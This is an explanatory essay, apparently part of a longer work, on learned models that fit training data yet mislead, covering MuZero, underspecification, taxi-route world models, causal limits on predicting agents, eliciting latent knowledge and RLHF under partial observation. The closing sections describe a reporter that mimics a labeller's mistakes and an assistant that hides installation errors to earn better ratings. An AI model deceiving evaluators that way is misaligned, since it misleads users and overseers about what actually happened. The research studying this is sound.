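### MuZero's learned model

MuZero, a program from DeepMind researchers, is the best-known system of this kind. It plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and also plays Atari video games. It turns each observation into an internal state, predicts how possible actions would change that state, and searches the predicted futures for a good move. It is trained to predict rewards, values and its own choices of action, but not the next image or board. *Proper Value Equivalence* shows that, under mild assumptions, this training reduces an upper limit on the error in proper value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)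 calls the approach a "task-relevant misspecification", because the model should be right about values even where it is wrong about observations.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far the trained model meets this goal. The study trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It gave each agent's model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward the model predicted with the reward in the real environment.

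The models' predictions for an agent's own policy were very accurate over one or a few steps but less accurate over longer horizons of up to ten steps (five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data. They were worse for other policies. He and colleagues tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and the prediction error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

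They also used the models from saved versions of each agent to predict how well its policies from other stages of training would perform. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search cannot find a good policy if the model undervalues it.

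The planning experiments support this. MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions that its learned policy favours. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than planning with the true rules. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the learned policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. (To isolate the model's contribution, these tests replaced MuZero's usual estimates at the end of each search path with random play inside the model.)

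The results fit the theory, since training on one policy leaves the model's predictions for other policies poorly constrained. But they don't show that value-based training is the cause. The agents also had less data on actions they rarely took, and a model trained to predict images might have the same weakness. The paper leaves a comparison with such a model to future work.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined the internal states more directly in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero on Go (on a small board), Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder that turned internal states back into boards or images. The decoded boards and images became less accurate as the model predicted further ahead. In the Atari games, they deteriorated sharply beyond five steps, the furthest it had predicted in training. Some of the blur may come from the decoder itself.

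In Gomoku, where a player wins with five stones in a row, the search included impossible positions, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after one side had won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but the model's predicted values still matched the game's result up to about ten moves past the end.

Errors in MuZero's learned model did not always hurt its play. Guei and colleagues varied how many possible continuations MuZero examined before each move. More search improved its play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where it already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of continuations. A larger search relies on the model further into the future, so it can reveal errors that did not affect play with a smaller search.

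Training can also favour a merged model over the true one. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that this happens with MuZero's type of loss when the model makes random predictions. The usual calculation draws one next state from the model and one from the world, then squares the difference in value. In the van example, the true model has an average loss of 30, with 15 from the randomness of the world and 15 from that of the model. The model that always predicts the ring road has an average loss of only 15.

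Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting an estimate of the variation in the model's own predictions. Both models then have the same loss again, 15, so the correction doesn't favour the true model. They also prove that a deterministic model can be value equivalent over one step in a random world, which supports the usual practice of giving MuZero such a model. In their experiments, though, stochastic models performed better in some environments.

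### Offsetting errors

Guei and colleagues found that MuZero overestimated some future positions in Go and underestimated others. These errors partly cancelled out, so averages over many positions were more accurate than single estimates. Errors in belief and valuation, however, can cancel exactly.

Suppose two learners decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella. They lose something if they get caught in the rain without it, and a little if they carry it on a dry day. The accurate learner has the right probability of rain and the right losses. The distorted learner doubles the probability of rain and halves the loss from getting wet. It also underestimates the probability of a dry day and overestimates the loss from carrying the umbrella on one by the same factor.

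| | Accurate learner | Distorted learner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Loss in the rain without an umbrella | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of carrying it on a dry day | 1 | 4/3 |
| Expected loss without an umbrella | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Expected loss with an umbrella | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8 |

Both learners carry the umbrella. They also make the same choice after any evidence about the day's weather, provided they agree on how likely that evidence is on rainy and on dry days. Suppose a clear morning sky occurs on 10 percent of rainy days and 70 percent of dry days. After seeing one, the accurate learner lowers its probability of rain to about 0.03 and the distorted learner to about 0.09. The accurate learner's expected loss is then about 0.34 without the umbrella and 0.97 with it, while the distorted learner's is about 0.43 without it and 1.22 with it. Both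 leave the umbrella at home, because for each learner the expected loss from carrying it is exactly 2.8 times the expected loss from leaving it.

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of rain by one number and the probability of dry weather by another, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Both learners use the same two multipliers. The rescaling differs between learners, but it affects each learner's two options equally, so it cannot change which option the learner chooses.

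The match breaks when the stakes change and the distorted learner doesn't adjust the new loss to offset its false belief. Suppose both learners switch to an old coat and now put the loss from getting wet at 3. The accurate learner compares 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 with 0.8 and leaves the umbrella behind. The distorted learner compares 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 with 0.8 and carries it. If the distorted learner had halved the new loss to 1.5, as it halved the old one, it would also have left the umbrella behind.

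A learner can also do worse by correcting only one of its errors. Suppose the distorted learner studies a long weather log and lowers its usual probability of rain to 0.2 but keeps its distorted valuations. It now expects a loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1 without the umbrella and 0.8 × 4/3 ≈ 1.07 with it, so it leaves the umbrella at home. Its true expected loss rises from 0.8 to 2. Outcome-based selection would therefore favour a learner that kept both errors over one that corrected only its belief about rain.

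### State-dependent utility

The umbrella case is an example of what decision theorists call state-dependent utility, in which the value of a result depends on the state of the world. A person's choices depend on probabilities and values only through their products. The choices therefore stay the same if we multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide the values in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. In the umbrella case, the multipliers are 2 for rain and 3/4 for dry weather.

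Leonard Savage's theory derives a person's probabilities from their choices, but it assumes that a prize has the same value in every state of the world. Without that assumption, someone who pays a high price for fire insurance may be overestimating the chance of a fire, or may find a loss by fire especially painful.

Small bets on the weather could distinguish the two umbrella learners, but only if a coin is worth the same to them in rain and in sunshine. If the distorted learner values a coin at half its true worth on rainy days and 4/3 of its true worth on dry days, it will accept exactly the same bets as the accurate one. Asking each learner for its probability of rain would reveal the difference only if both state the beliefs they act on.

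### Planners and rewards

The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour cannot uniquely determine the two.

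Someone who carries an umbrella whenever rain is likely may want to stay dry and be choosing sensibly, but they would behave the same way if they loved getting soaked and always picked the option they liked least. If one planner turns reward *R* into a set of actions, a second planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then plans the same way turns −*R* into the same actions.

Changing the stakes distinguishes the two umbrella learners if they accept the new figures at face value. It does not distinguish these two people, because the second person's bad choices cancel out their unusual wants in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that observing a person in more environments does not solve the problem.

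Preferring the simplest explanation gives at best a weak reason to reject the second account, because reversing a sign adds very little complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot separate the true pair from others that would lead to very bad results by the person's real standards. They conclude that the program needs assumptions about what people want or how their choices relate to what they want, and that observation alone cannot supply these. One such assumption, which most people would accept and which is probably right, is that nobody systematically picks what they like least.

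For prediction, it makes no difference which pair is right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, compares the problem to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. But a program that has to help someone needs an accurate model of what they want. An assistant with the wrong pair could correctly predict every trip with the umbrella and still hide it in an attempt to help.

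### Rewards that fit the same data

Even if the planner is known, several rewards may fit the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies these ambiguities by the type of data, such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between two courses of action. Some ambiguity may remain even with infinite data. The paper also considers what the learned reward is for, since an ambiguity is harmless if it doesn't affect the intended use.

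Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the behavior of an expert who always acts optimally doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards. Whether this matters depends on how the learned reward is used. A program that only has to copy the expert doesn't need the scale. But if an engineer later subtracts the cost of electricity from the learned reward, a reward twice as large as the true one makes the program use too much power.

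Errors can also cancel over time. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned a false reward of 5 for entering the kitchen and a false penalty of 5 for leaving it. On any route that starts and ends outside the kitchen, the two errors add up to zero, so comparing complete routes never reveals them. If the owner lets the robot finish its route anywhere, the false reward for entering gives it a reason to finish in the kitchen.

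## Differences in situations and interventions the data never cover

Many distortions, like the cleaning robot's false rewards, cause errors only in situations that training and testing leave out. Others cause errors only when someone sets a variable that the learner has so far only observed.

### An epidemic seen only from its start

Health officials often have to forecast an epidemic from its first few weeks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) uses this task to show that the right kind of model can fit its data closely and still produce a very inaccurate forecast.

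Their model divides a population of *N* people into the susceptible (*S*), the infected (*I*) and the recovered (*R*):

d*S*/d*t* = −*βSI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = *βSI*/*N* − *I*/*D*

d*R*/d*t* = *I*/*D*

Here *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious, so 1/*D* is the recovery rate. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible. *S*/*N* is then close to 1, and the equation for infections becomes

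d*I*/d*t* ≈ (*β* − 1/*D*)*I*

Infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. Early case counts reveal this difference, but not *β* or *D* separately.

Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, which doubles them about once a week. All three pairs of values in the table below fit that growth. The later course of the epidemic depends on the product *βD*, which is the number of people one infected person would infect in a fully susceptible population. Infections peak when *S*/*N* has fallen to 1/(*βD*), and the equations then give the infected share of the population as

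1 − (1 + ln *βD*)/(*βD*)

| *β* (per day) | *D* (days) | Early growth (per day) | *βD* | Infected at the peak | Early growth if contacts halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 15.3% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.3% | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5% | −0.2 |

In a city of a million people, this is the difference between about 153,000 people infected at once and about 15,000. The three versions also predict different effects from restrictions. Halving everyone's contacts halves *β*. Infections would then hold steady if *β* had been 0.2, but fall by about 18 percent a day if it had been 0.6.

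The early curves differ slightly because growth slows as people become immune, and it slows a little sooner when *β* is high. But when one person in 1,000 is infected, the growth rate is still about 0.0996 with *β* = 0.2 and 0.0964 with *β* = 0.6. Errors in counting cases could easily hide a gap of that size.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the model itself, so the learner had the correct equations and only had to find *β* and *D*. It used gradient descent, and the starting value of *D* determined its forecast. Two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists narrow the choice of fit with outside knowledge, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet. Rainfall similarly helps narrow the choice in Koopmans's market.

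### The same training run fifty times

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This condition is weaker than observational equivalence because the models need only match in their total score.

Underspecification also differs from a more familiar failure. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks improved its score, so any well-trained copy would probably use them too. If training is underspecified, copies should instead behave differently from each other once conditions change.

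In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training the same model many times and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial settings. They then compared the copies on held-out data and on stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary testing does not cover. The models are long out of date, but the design is still a standard way to look for the problem.

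| Task and model | Copies | Result on held-out data | Result on the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% correct (standard deviation 0.11 points) | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct (standard deviation 2.4 points) |
| Photographs, BiT | 30 | 86.2% correct (standard deviation 0.09 points) | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct (standard deviation 1.9 points) |
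| Similarity of sentences, BERT | 100 | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of gender bias with job statistics from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Meaning of pronouns, BERT | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation of gender bias with job statistics from 0.26 to 0.51 |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was also a poor guide to its score on damaged ones. The problem remained in BiT, a larger model that had first learned from a much bigger collection of images.

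The stress test for BERT, a language model, measured whether it linked jobs to genders. For example, it might rate "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". In some copies these links closely followed the share of women in each job in the United States, while in others they followed it much less closely. A copy's score on held-out data gave little indication of how closely its links matched those shares.

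The medical evidence was less clear. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from training than on ordinary test images (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a model for skin conditions varied more on one skin type than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). The spread had also looked large on another skin type, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues treat the skin results as exploratory.

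They also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, this time varying which of several closely correlated genetic markers each model used. The models performed about equally well on people from the mostly British population that supplied the training data. Their ranking in that group barely predicted their ranking in a "non-British" group, with a correlation of 0.135.

Models with equal scores can disagree on many individual cases, even on ordinary data. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16 percent of the held-out photographs, so they were not observationally equivalent. They disagreed on 51 percent of the photographs in ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in varied settings. The experiments mainly show that a total score is a poor basis for choosing between models.

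A theoretical result in the same paper comes closer to equivalence. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simple network whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. Two such networks with different random layers have indistinguishable errors on ordinary data when the networks and their training set are very large. Yet for each network there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. A single stress test would be unlikely to find both weaknesses.

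### What later studies of random seeds add

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that if retraining one medical imaging model can produce a statistically significant difference in scores, a similar difference between two designs is weak evidence that either is better. The paper adds variation between random seeds, at levels taken from earlier studies, to simulated comparisons of models. This raises the amount of evidence a researcher needs to claim that one model outperforms another. The paper describes the work as preliminary.

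Other recent results are more reassuring. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three language models, identical except for their random seeds, on 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and configuration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst of the three averaged 0.061, and in half the combinations it was no more than 0.020. The few phenomena with larger gaps tended to be those where all three models did relatively badly. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four small language models with different seeds developed very similar large-scale internal structure, although it leaves some differences unexplained.

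These studies suggest that the random seed affects some abilities less than one might expect from the 2020 results. But agreement between copies is not evidence of accuracy, because copies that share their data and design can also share a distortion. Copies of the skin-cancer classifier, for example, would probably all rely on ink. Retraining also samples only the solutions that one procedure tends to reach, which may be a small part of the equivalence class. Seed experiments can therefore show that the data leave a question open, but can't rule this out.

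### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn a city's street map from directions alone. They generated routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training example listed the origin, the destination and a series of turns such as north or southeast. They trained the models to predict the next turn.

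One model learned from 2.9 million shortest-path routes, and another from 91 million random walks through the streets. A third learned from shortest paths through a map with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and its results were close to those of the shortest-path model. On new pairs of origin and destination, at least 96 percent of every model's routes were valid, and 97 percent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Each model's predicted next turn was almost always legal.

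A model would need the correct map to predict a legal turn after every possible route, but it needs much less to predict one almost every time. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. An examiner may have to look hundreds of moves ahead to tell two positions apart.

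Vafa and colleagues designed two tests that look further ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If the intersections or destinations differ, the model should find the continuations that are valid after only one of the routes. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a valid way to the destination.

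| Test | Shortest-path model | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same state, same continuations (precision) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Different states, differences found (recall) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0.00 | 0.97 |
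| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The fall to 0.69 is worse than it looks. The shortest-path routes in the training data average about 40 steps, and at a rate of 1 percent about two-thirds of routes that long contain no detour at all. The model therefore probably failed on most of the rides in which it did meet one. It had learned from routes that never left the shortest path, so a single wrong turn put it in a situation that training had hardly covered. (A related failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.)

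Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. Their method favoured the model, adding a false street only when its routes could not fit the real ones. The resulting map still looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers. As a check, they added random errors to routes from the true map, at the model's error rate, and drew a map from those routes. This second map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model had an incoherent map and was not just making occasional errors.

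They found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unexpected moves on it, while one trained on artificially generated games kept playing almost perfectly. Expert games, like shortest paths, cover only a narrow range of the situations that the rules allow.

### The map inside the taxi model

The conclusion about the random-walk model has not held up well. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's internal states and found a highly accurate map of Manhattan. They could read the taxi's position from these states with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. For 99.4 percent of intersections, the internal pattern for the intersection also gave exactly the right set of legal turns.

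The model also used this map. Beckmann and colleagues edited its internal state to place the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

The model mainly had trouble tracking the taxi's position on the map. It stored thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the taxi's true position weakened, the pattern for another intersection could become stronger and lead to an illegal turn. This tended to happen when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of those in ordinary rides and 5.4 percent in the test used to reconstruct the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the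 share of rides in that test with no illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

These errors were not random slips spread evenly over the routes, which may be why the comparison with randomly inserted errors had pointed to a faulty map. Vafa and colleagues' diagnosis holds up much better for the models trained on shortest paths. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 12.7 percent of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1 percent in the one that imitated traffic. (Vafa and colleagues had found the right intersection in over 90 percent of examples, but they used a different method and averaged over examples instead of counting intersections.)

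A failure can therefore be as hard to interpret as a success, because outcomes depend on both the stored map and everything the model does to locate itself and choose a turn. With frequent, deliberately awkward detours, a smaller random-walk model completed 77.5 percent of rides, compared with 63.1 percent for the large one, although their maps were about equally easy to read. The smaller model lost track of its location less often, so ranking the two by their outcomes would reveal little about which had the better map.

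### Setting a variable instead of watching it

Training on a wider range of routes gave the taxi models a better map. But a wider range of situations may still not be enough to learn what happens when someone changes how the world works.

Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy has three levels of questions. The lowest is association, such as whether patients with good blood pressure recover more often. The second is intervention, such as whether patients would recover more often if a drug improved their blood pressure. The highest is counterfactual, such as whether a particular patient who did not recover would have recovered with the other treatment. Answers at one level generally do not determine the answers at a higher level, a result known as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

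In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) apply this to an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The system is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of both treatments in its training environment, including how blood pressure and recovery vary together under each. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets every patient's blood pressure to 1 (good). Which treatment will the system choose?

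Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, and neither the doctors nor the system can tell them apart. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the results of treatments 0 and 1, in that order, and a result of 1 means the patient does well.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Results without the second drug, both models | Results with the second drug, model A | Results with the second drug, model B |
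|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the second drug, the two models agree on every type of patient under both treatments, so no trial of the two treatments, however large, could distinguish them. With the second drug, types 1 and 4 stay as they were, because their blood pressure was already good. The models differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has ever observed with good blood pressure. Treatment 1 is better by 0.8 to 0.2 according to model A, but treatment 0 is better by 0.8 to 0.4 according to model B.

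Patients whose blood pressure is naturally good are all of types 1 and 4, but the second drug would give the same blood pressure to people who may respond quite differently to treatment. The results of the first group, which average 0.5 with treatment 0 and 1 with treatment 1, therefore don't show which treatment is better for patients who take the second drug.

Now suppose model A is true, and that one candidate system has learned model A and another has learned model B. Both choose treatment 1 in training and get the same results, so we cannot use outcomes to select the accurate one. Once patients take the second drug, the system with model B switches to treatment 0 and averages 0.2 when it could have averaged 0.8.

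### When an observer can rule out a decision

The records still contain some information about patients who take the second drug. The 40 percent with naturally good blood pressure will respond as before, so only the responses of the other 60 percent are uncertain. Treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4, so its average must be between 0.4, if it fails for everyone else, and 1, if it works for everyone else. Treatment 0 works for type 4 but not type 1, so its average must be between 0.2 and 0.8.

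An observer can be sure that the system will reject treatment 0 only if the lowest possible average for treatment 1 is higher than the highest for treatment 0. It is not, because the difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. For treatment 1, the lowest possible average for treatment 0 minus the highest for treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both differences are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

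If *Z* is blood pressure and *Y* is the result, the smallest possible advantage of treatment *a* over treatment *b* is

Pr*ₐ*(*Z* = 1, *Y* = 1) + Pr*_b*(*Z* = 1, *Y* = 0) − 1

where the subscript shows which treatment the patients receive. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out *b* exactly when some alternative *a* makes this number positive. If no alternative does, there is always a pair of models that fit the same records and disagree about whether *b* is the best choice. (Their full theorem also covers systems that see further information about each patient.)

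The formula shows how much coverage an observer needs. Let *q* be the share of patients whose blood pressure is naturally good, and suppose the treatment doesn't affect it. The observer can then rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1 outperforms it among those patients by more than (1 − *q*)/*q*. In the example, the difference is 0.5 but would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible for results between 0 and 1. With the same difference, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of patients had naturally good blood pressure. If half or fewer do, no result can rule it out.

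In this case, the data narrow the range of treatment 1's possible advantage from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. These limits hold for any system that correctly predicts the treatments' effects and chooses what it expects to be best, whatever its internal design. Real systems may not meet either condition. On a poster about the work, Bellot and colleagues say that the limits are looser for a less competent system, and that knowing which variables influence which in the system's model can tighten them. The limits also allow for every possible causal model, including some that a given learner would be very unlikely to acquire. An observer with good reasons to rule out those models could predict more.

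Bellot and colleagues show that an observer cannot infer from behaviour alone whether a system regards its own decisions as harmful or fair. Harm and fairness are often defined by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise, which puts them on the highest level of the causal hierarchy.

### What demonstrations leave out

Unlike the medical system, which had seen the effects of both treatments, many learners only watch someone else act. In the preprint *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) identifies two reasons why such learners may not know what their own actions would do.

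Data can fail to distinguish two explanations because the demonstrator never tries some of the actions, but this can also happen when the demonstrator tries them all. Suppose a doctor treats only the half of her patients whose scans look promising, and the scans don't appear in the records. Every patient she treats recovers, and nobody else does. The treatment may be a cure, or it may do nothing and the patients with promising scans would have recovered anyway. Both explanations fit the records exactly. If she treated everyone, all of them would recover under the first explanation and only half under the second.

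Records of this kind are enough to determine the effect of an action if the demonstrator sometimes takes each action in each situation of interest and the records include every confounder, such as the scan results.

Learning to predict the future does not solve the problem either. World-action models, which some robots use, first predict what will happen next, perhaps as a video, and then infer the action that goes with it. Yu proves that if such a model learns perfectly from demonstrations and samples from its predictions, it chooses each action exactly as often as a model that copies the demonstrator directly. Its predictions describe what happens when the demonstrator chooses the actions. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so predicting the future may still make learning faster or easier.

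Yu then calculates how much this ignorance can cost. A demonstrator always takes action 0, which yields 1/2. Action 1 yields 1 in one environment and 0 in another. The demonstrations are the same in both environments, so a learner that has only the demonstrations must behave the same way in both. Let *p* be its probability of choosing action 1. Its regret, meaning how far its average result falls short of the best possible, is

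(1 − *p*)/2 where action 1 is good, and *p*/2 where action 1 is bad.

At least one of these is 1/4 or more, whatever *p* is. A learner that tosses a coin does as well as possible, with a regret of 1/4 in both environments. A perfect imitator always takes action 0, and its regret is 1/2 if action 1 was good. A single trial of action 1 reveals which environment the learner is in and lets it reduce its regret to zero.

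The theorem concerns one pair of environments built for the purpose, so it shows that losses of this size are possible but not that they are typical. It also leaves out what the learner loses by running the trial. In the environment where action 1 is bad, trying it once yields 0 instead of 1/2. If the action's results varied between attempts, the learner would need more than one trial.

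## When the outcome is itself a measurement that can mislead

Most of the outcomes so far were accurate but incomplete. Outcomes can also be wrong, because they often reach a learner through a sensor or a judge that can make mistakes. When the world is in state *w*, the score then depends on an appearance *O*(*w*), such as camera footage. A model of the appearances earns the same score as a model of the world wherever the appearances are accurate.

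*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A program called the predictor takes camera footage and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions that lead to footage they like. Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. They might end with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a picture of it in front of the camera, so that the footage still looks perfect.

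The predictor needs information about the theft to predict this footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a read-out that turns the predictor's internal state into answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Training could produce two very different reporters:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond and converts its position into "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
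- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | "Yes, it's there" | "Yes, it's there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No, it's gone" | "No, it's gone" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a convincing picture | "No, it's gone" | "Yes, it's there" |

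Both reporters use the same predictor, so they share a representation function. The human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a good picture of one, even though the predictor represents them differently.

### From a tie to a disadvantage

People can label only the cases they understand, so the simplest training plan uses easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Suppose people label 1,000 such cases, all correctly. Both reporters score 100 percent, so no rule based on scores can select the direct translator over the other reporter.

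Suppose 20 of the cases contain a convincing picture, and the labeller wrongly marks the diamond as safe. The direct translator gives the true answer in all 20, which are scored as errors, so it gets 98 percent. The human simulator repeats the labeller's mistakes and gets 100 percent. The two reporters scored the same when the labels were correct, but selecting by score now favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

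More data makes this worse. If 2 percent of labels contain such mistakes, the first 150 cases have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, which would put the human simulator ahead.

The human simulator gains only from mistakes it can predict. If the labeller had instead pressed the wrong key in 20 random cases, neither reporter could predict which ones, and both would score about 98 percent.

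Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove general versions of both results. They call an answer honest if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability, so an honest answer can still be false. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible score in all situations is dishonest, because it must reproduce those mistakes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training procedure that does not favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

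The second theorem shows only that this can happen, not that it is likely. The first is about learners that score perfectly, so a real learner might stay honest if it never picks up the pattern in the mistakes. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables. Honesty therefore isn't guaranteed even without the problem that most concerns Christiano and colleagues, which is translating between two ways of seeing the world.

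Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about handling wrong labels. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. Suppose the critic persuades the labeller to withdraw 15 of the 20 wrong labels. The direct translator now gets 980 of the remaining 985 cases right, or 99.5 percent. The human simulator still leads, but by less, and a modest preference for the direct translator from some other source might make up the difference. Withdrawing all 20 wrong labels would restore the tie but would not put the direct translator ahead.

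### What an evaluator's beliefs leave open

The same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences. In a simple version, an evaluator compares two runs of a program and picks the better one. The training system uses many such choices to infer how good each run is (its return), then trains the program to produce runs with high returns.

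Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the evaluator sees only part of each run. Let *G*(*s*) be the true return of run *s*, and let *B*(*s* | *o*) be the probability the evaluator gives to *s* after seeing *o*. The return the evaluator expects is

*V*(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*)

summed over all runs. The evaluator prefers *o* to *o*′ with a probability that depends only on *V*(*o*) − *V*(*o*′), and the larger the difference, the more reliably they choose the better-looking run. Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it treats *V* as if it were *G*.

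In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The version below uses invented returns. Half of all attempts fail, and the user sees only a log. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90 percent chance that it never tried. When the log shows success, the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to have been set to show errors or to hide them.

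| Result | Log | True return | Return the user expects | Another set of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, set to show errors | Success | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Success, set to hide errors | Success | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Failure, error shown | Error | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Failure, error hidden | Empty | −5 | −0.5 | −5 |
| No attempt | Empty | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

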